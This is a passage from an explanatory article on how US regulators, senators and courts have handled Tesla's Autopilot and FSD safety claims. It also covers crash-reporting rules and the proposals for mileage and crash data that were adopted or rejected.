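In the United States, NHTSA looks for defects in vehicles, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising. When Reuters asked NHTSA about Tesla's safety claims for its May 2026 investigation, NHTSA referred the questions to the FTC, which declined to comment. The FTC had taken no enforcement action against Tesla, although consumer groups and senators had asked it to look into the marketing of Autopilot and FSD.

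In June, Democratic Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA to ask whether it had evaluated the claims that FSD is seven or ten times safer, and whether it had requested the data behind them. They also asked about Tesla's five-second rule, about crashes that its telemetry might miss, and why NHTSA lets Tesla "redact all details" of its crashes. The Reuters investigation plainly prompted the letter, which cites it throughout.

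The senators' last question overstates the problem, since Tesla hides only three fields. They had stronger grounds for writing that NHTSA can reject a company's confidentiality claims but doesn't seem to reject Tesla's. NHTSA's acceptance of those claims had already helped Tesla in the Washington Post's lawsuit.

The senators wanted answers by July 6. NHTSA said it had received the letter and was reviewing it, according to Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026). The agency doesn't appear to have published a reply.

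### Two cases that came before the Reuters investigation

NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's crash reporting in August 2025 after finding many reports that Tesla had filed several months or more after the crash. Most were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla blamed a problem in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA wanted to find out why the reports were late and whether any were still missing, which would affect crash counts based on the public file.

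In December 2025 a California judge ruled that Tesla had engaged in deceptive marketing around Autopilot, according to a CNBC report that the Office of Senator Markey cites. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles had brought the case over how Tesla named and described its driver-assistance products. The judge proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in California, but the department gave the company time to change its marketing. Tesla dropped the word "Autopilot" from its advertising in the state and kept its licenses.

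The ruling is a more tangible result than any of the statistical checks has produced. But the court didn't have to decide how often Teslas crash, so the ruling isn't evidence for or against the sevenfold claim. A misleading name is also easier to challenge than a misleading ratio, because a judge can assess the name by reading the advertisement, while testing the ratio requires data that Tesla holds.

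### Proposals for better data

The senators want NHTSA to make companies report their mileage, the number of vehicles they operate, the type of road and the severity of each crash. Companies would also have to hand over the data and methods behind any safety claim they make publicly. That last demand is aimed most directly at advertising like Tesla's, and would let NHTSA check a claim without first opening a defect investigation.

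IIHS wants better data. Its president, David Harkey, said that Waymo's cars had proved safer than human drivers on a limited scale, but that the current system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". In its own study, the institute had encountered duplicate records and missing mileage data.

Mileage data would be most useful if companies broke it down by month, place, and whether a human was driving. Researchers could then match it to police data for the same city, as they already do for Waymo. Companies could eliminate most duplicates by keeping a single record for each crash and updating it as they learned more. They could also use the police injury scale, which would make incidents like the Dallas pothole easier to classify.

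In May 2026, the carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, urged NHTSA to drop the reporting requirement for Level 2 systems. The group says roughly half of new vehicles now offer such a system, so a rule that began with a minority of cars will soon cover most of them. Companies must also review every crash they hear about, including the many that turn out not to be reportable. To show the workload, the group cites about 18,000 injury, death and property damage claims and notices a year under an older reporting rule.

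The group's complaint about workload has some merit. NHTSA expects its order to take companies 19,208 hours a year, or about two hours per report, which seems low if it includes time spent on crashes that companies look into and discard. The group also objects that the data are of limited use because they aren't adjusted for mileage. Its members could fix that by reporting mileage, but the group doesn't offer this. Without Level 2 reports, the public would lose the federal record that reporters have used to trace deaths involving Autopilot and FSD.

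NHTSA kept Level 2 reporting, despite requests to end it, because the reports had informed numerous investigations. It also declined to expand the order because most of the proposed changes would add to the reporting burden or require a costly overhaul. Three weeks after it published this decision, the senators wrote asking for much of what it had refused.

| Proposed change | Main objection | Position by December 2026 |
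|---|---|---|
| Report mileage | NHTSA says the order is for finding defects, not for comparing crash rates | Not adopted |
| Submit the data behind public safety claims | NHTSA has given no public answer | Not adopted |
| Report near-misses and other incidents without a crash | NHTSA says this would increase the burden | Not adopted |
| Keep one record per crash | None on record | Partly adopted in 2025 |
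| Limit redactions | Tesla says competitors could use the data | Not adopted; a court mostly sided with Tesla |
| End Level 2 reporting | NHTSA says the reports help its investigations | Rejected |
| Cut the 30-second window to five seconds, as in the UN rules | NHTSA is keeping its current requirements | Rejected |

NHTSA made the partial change in 2025 as part of an effort to reduce paperwork. It ended most double reporting and stopped requiring companies to file updates when nothing had changed. Companies must still file an updated report when they learn something important, so researchers will still have some duplicates to remove.

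NHTSA's objection to mileage reporting is weakest for robotaxi companies, which run their own fleets and already know how far each car has driven. It is more reasonable for carmakers, because some of the cars they have sold can transmit little or no data. NHTSA could start with the robotaxi companies when it turns the order into a permanent regulation. For driver assistance, it could require mileage only from companies that advertise a crash rate, since they must already have counted the miles to calculate it.
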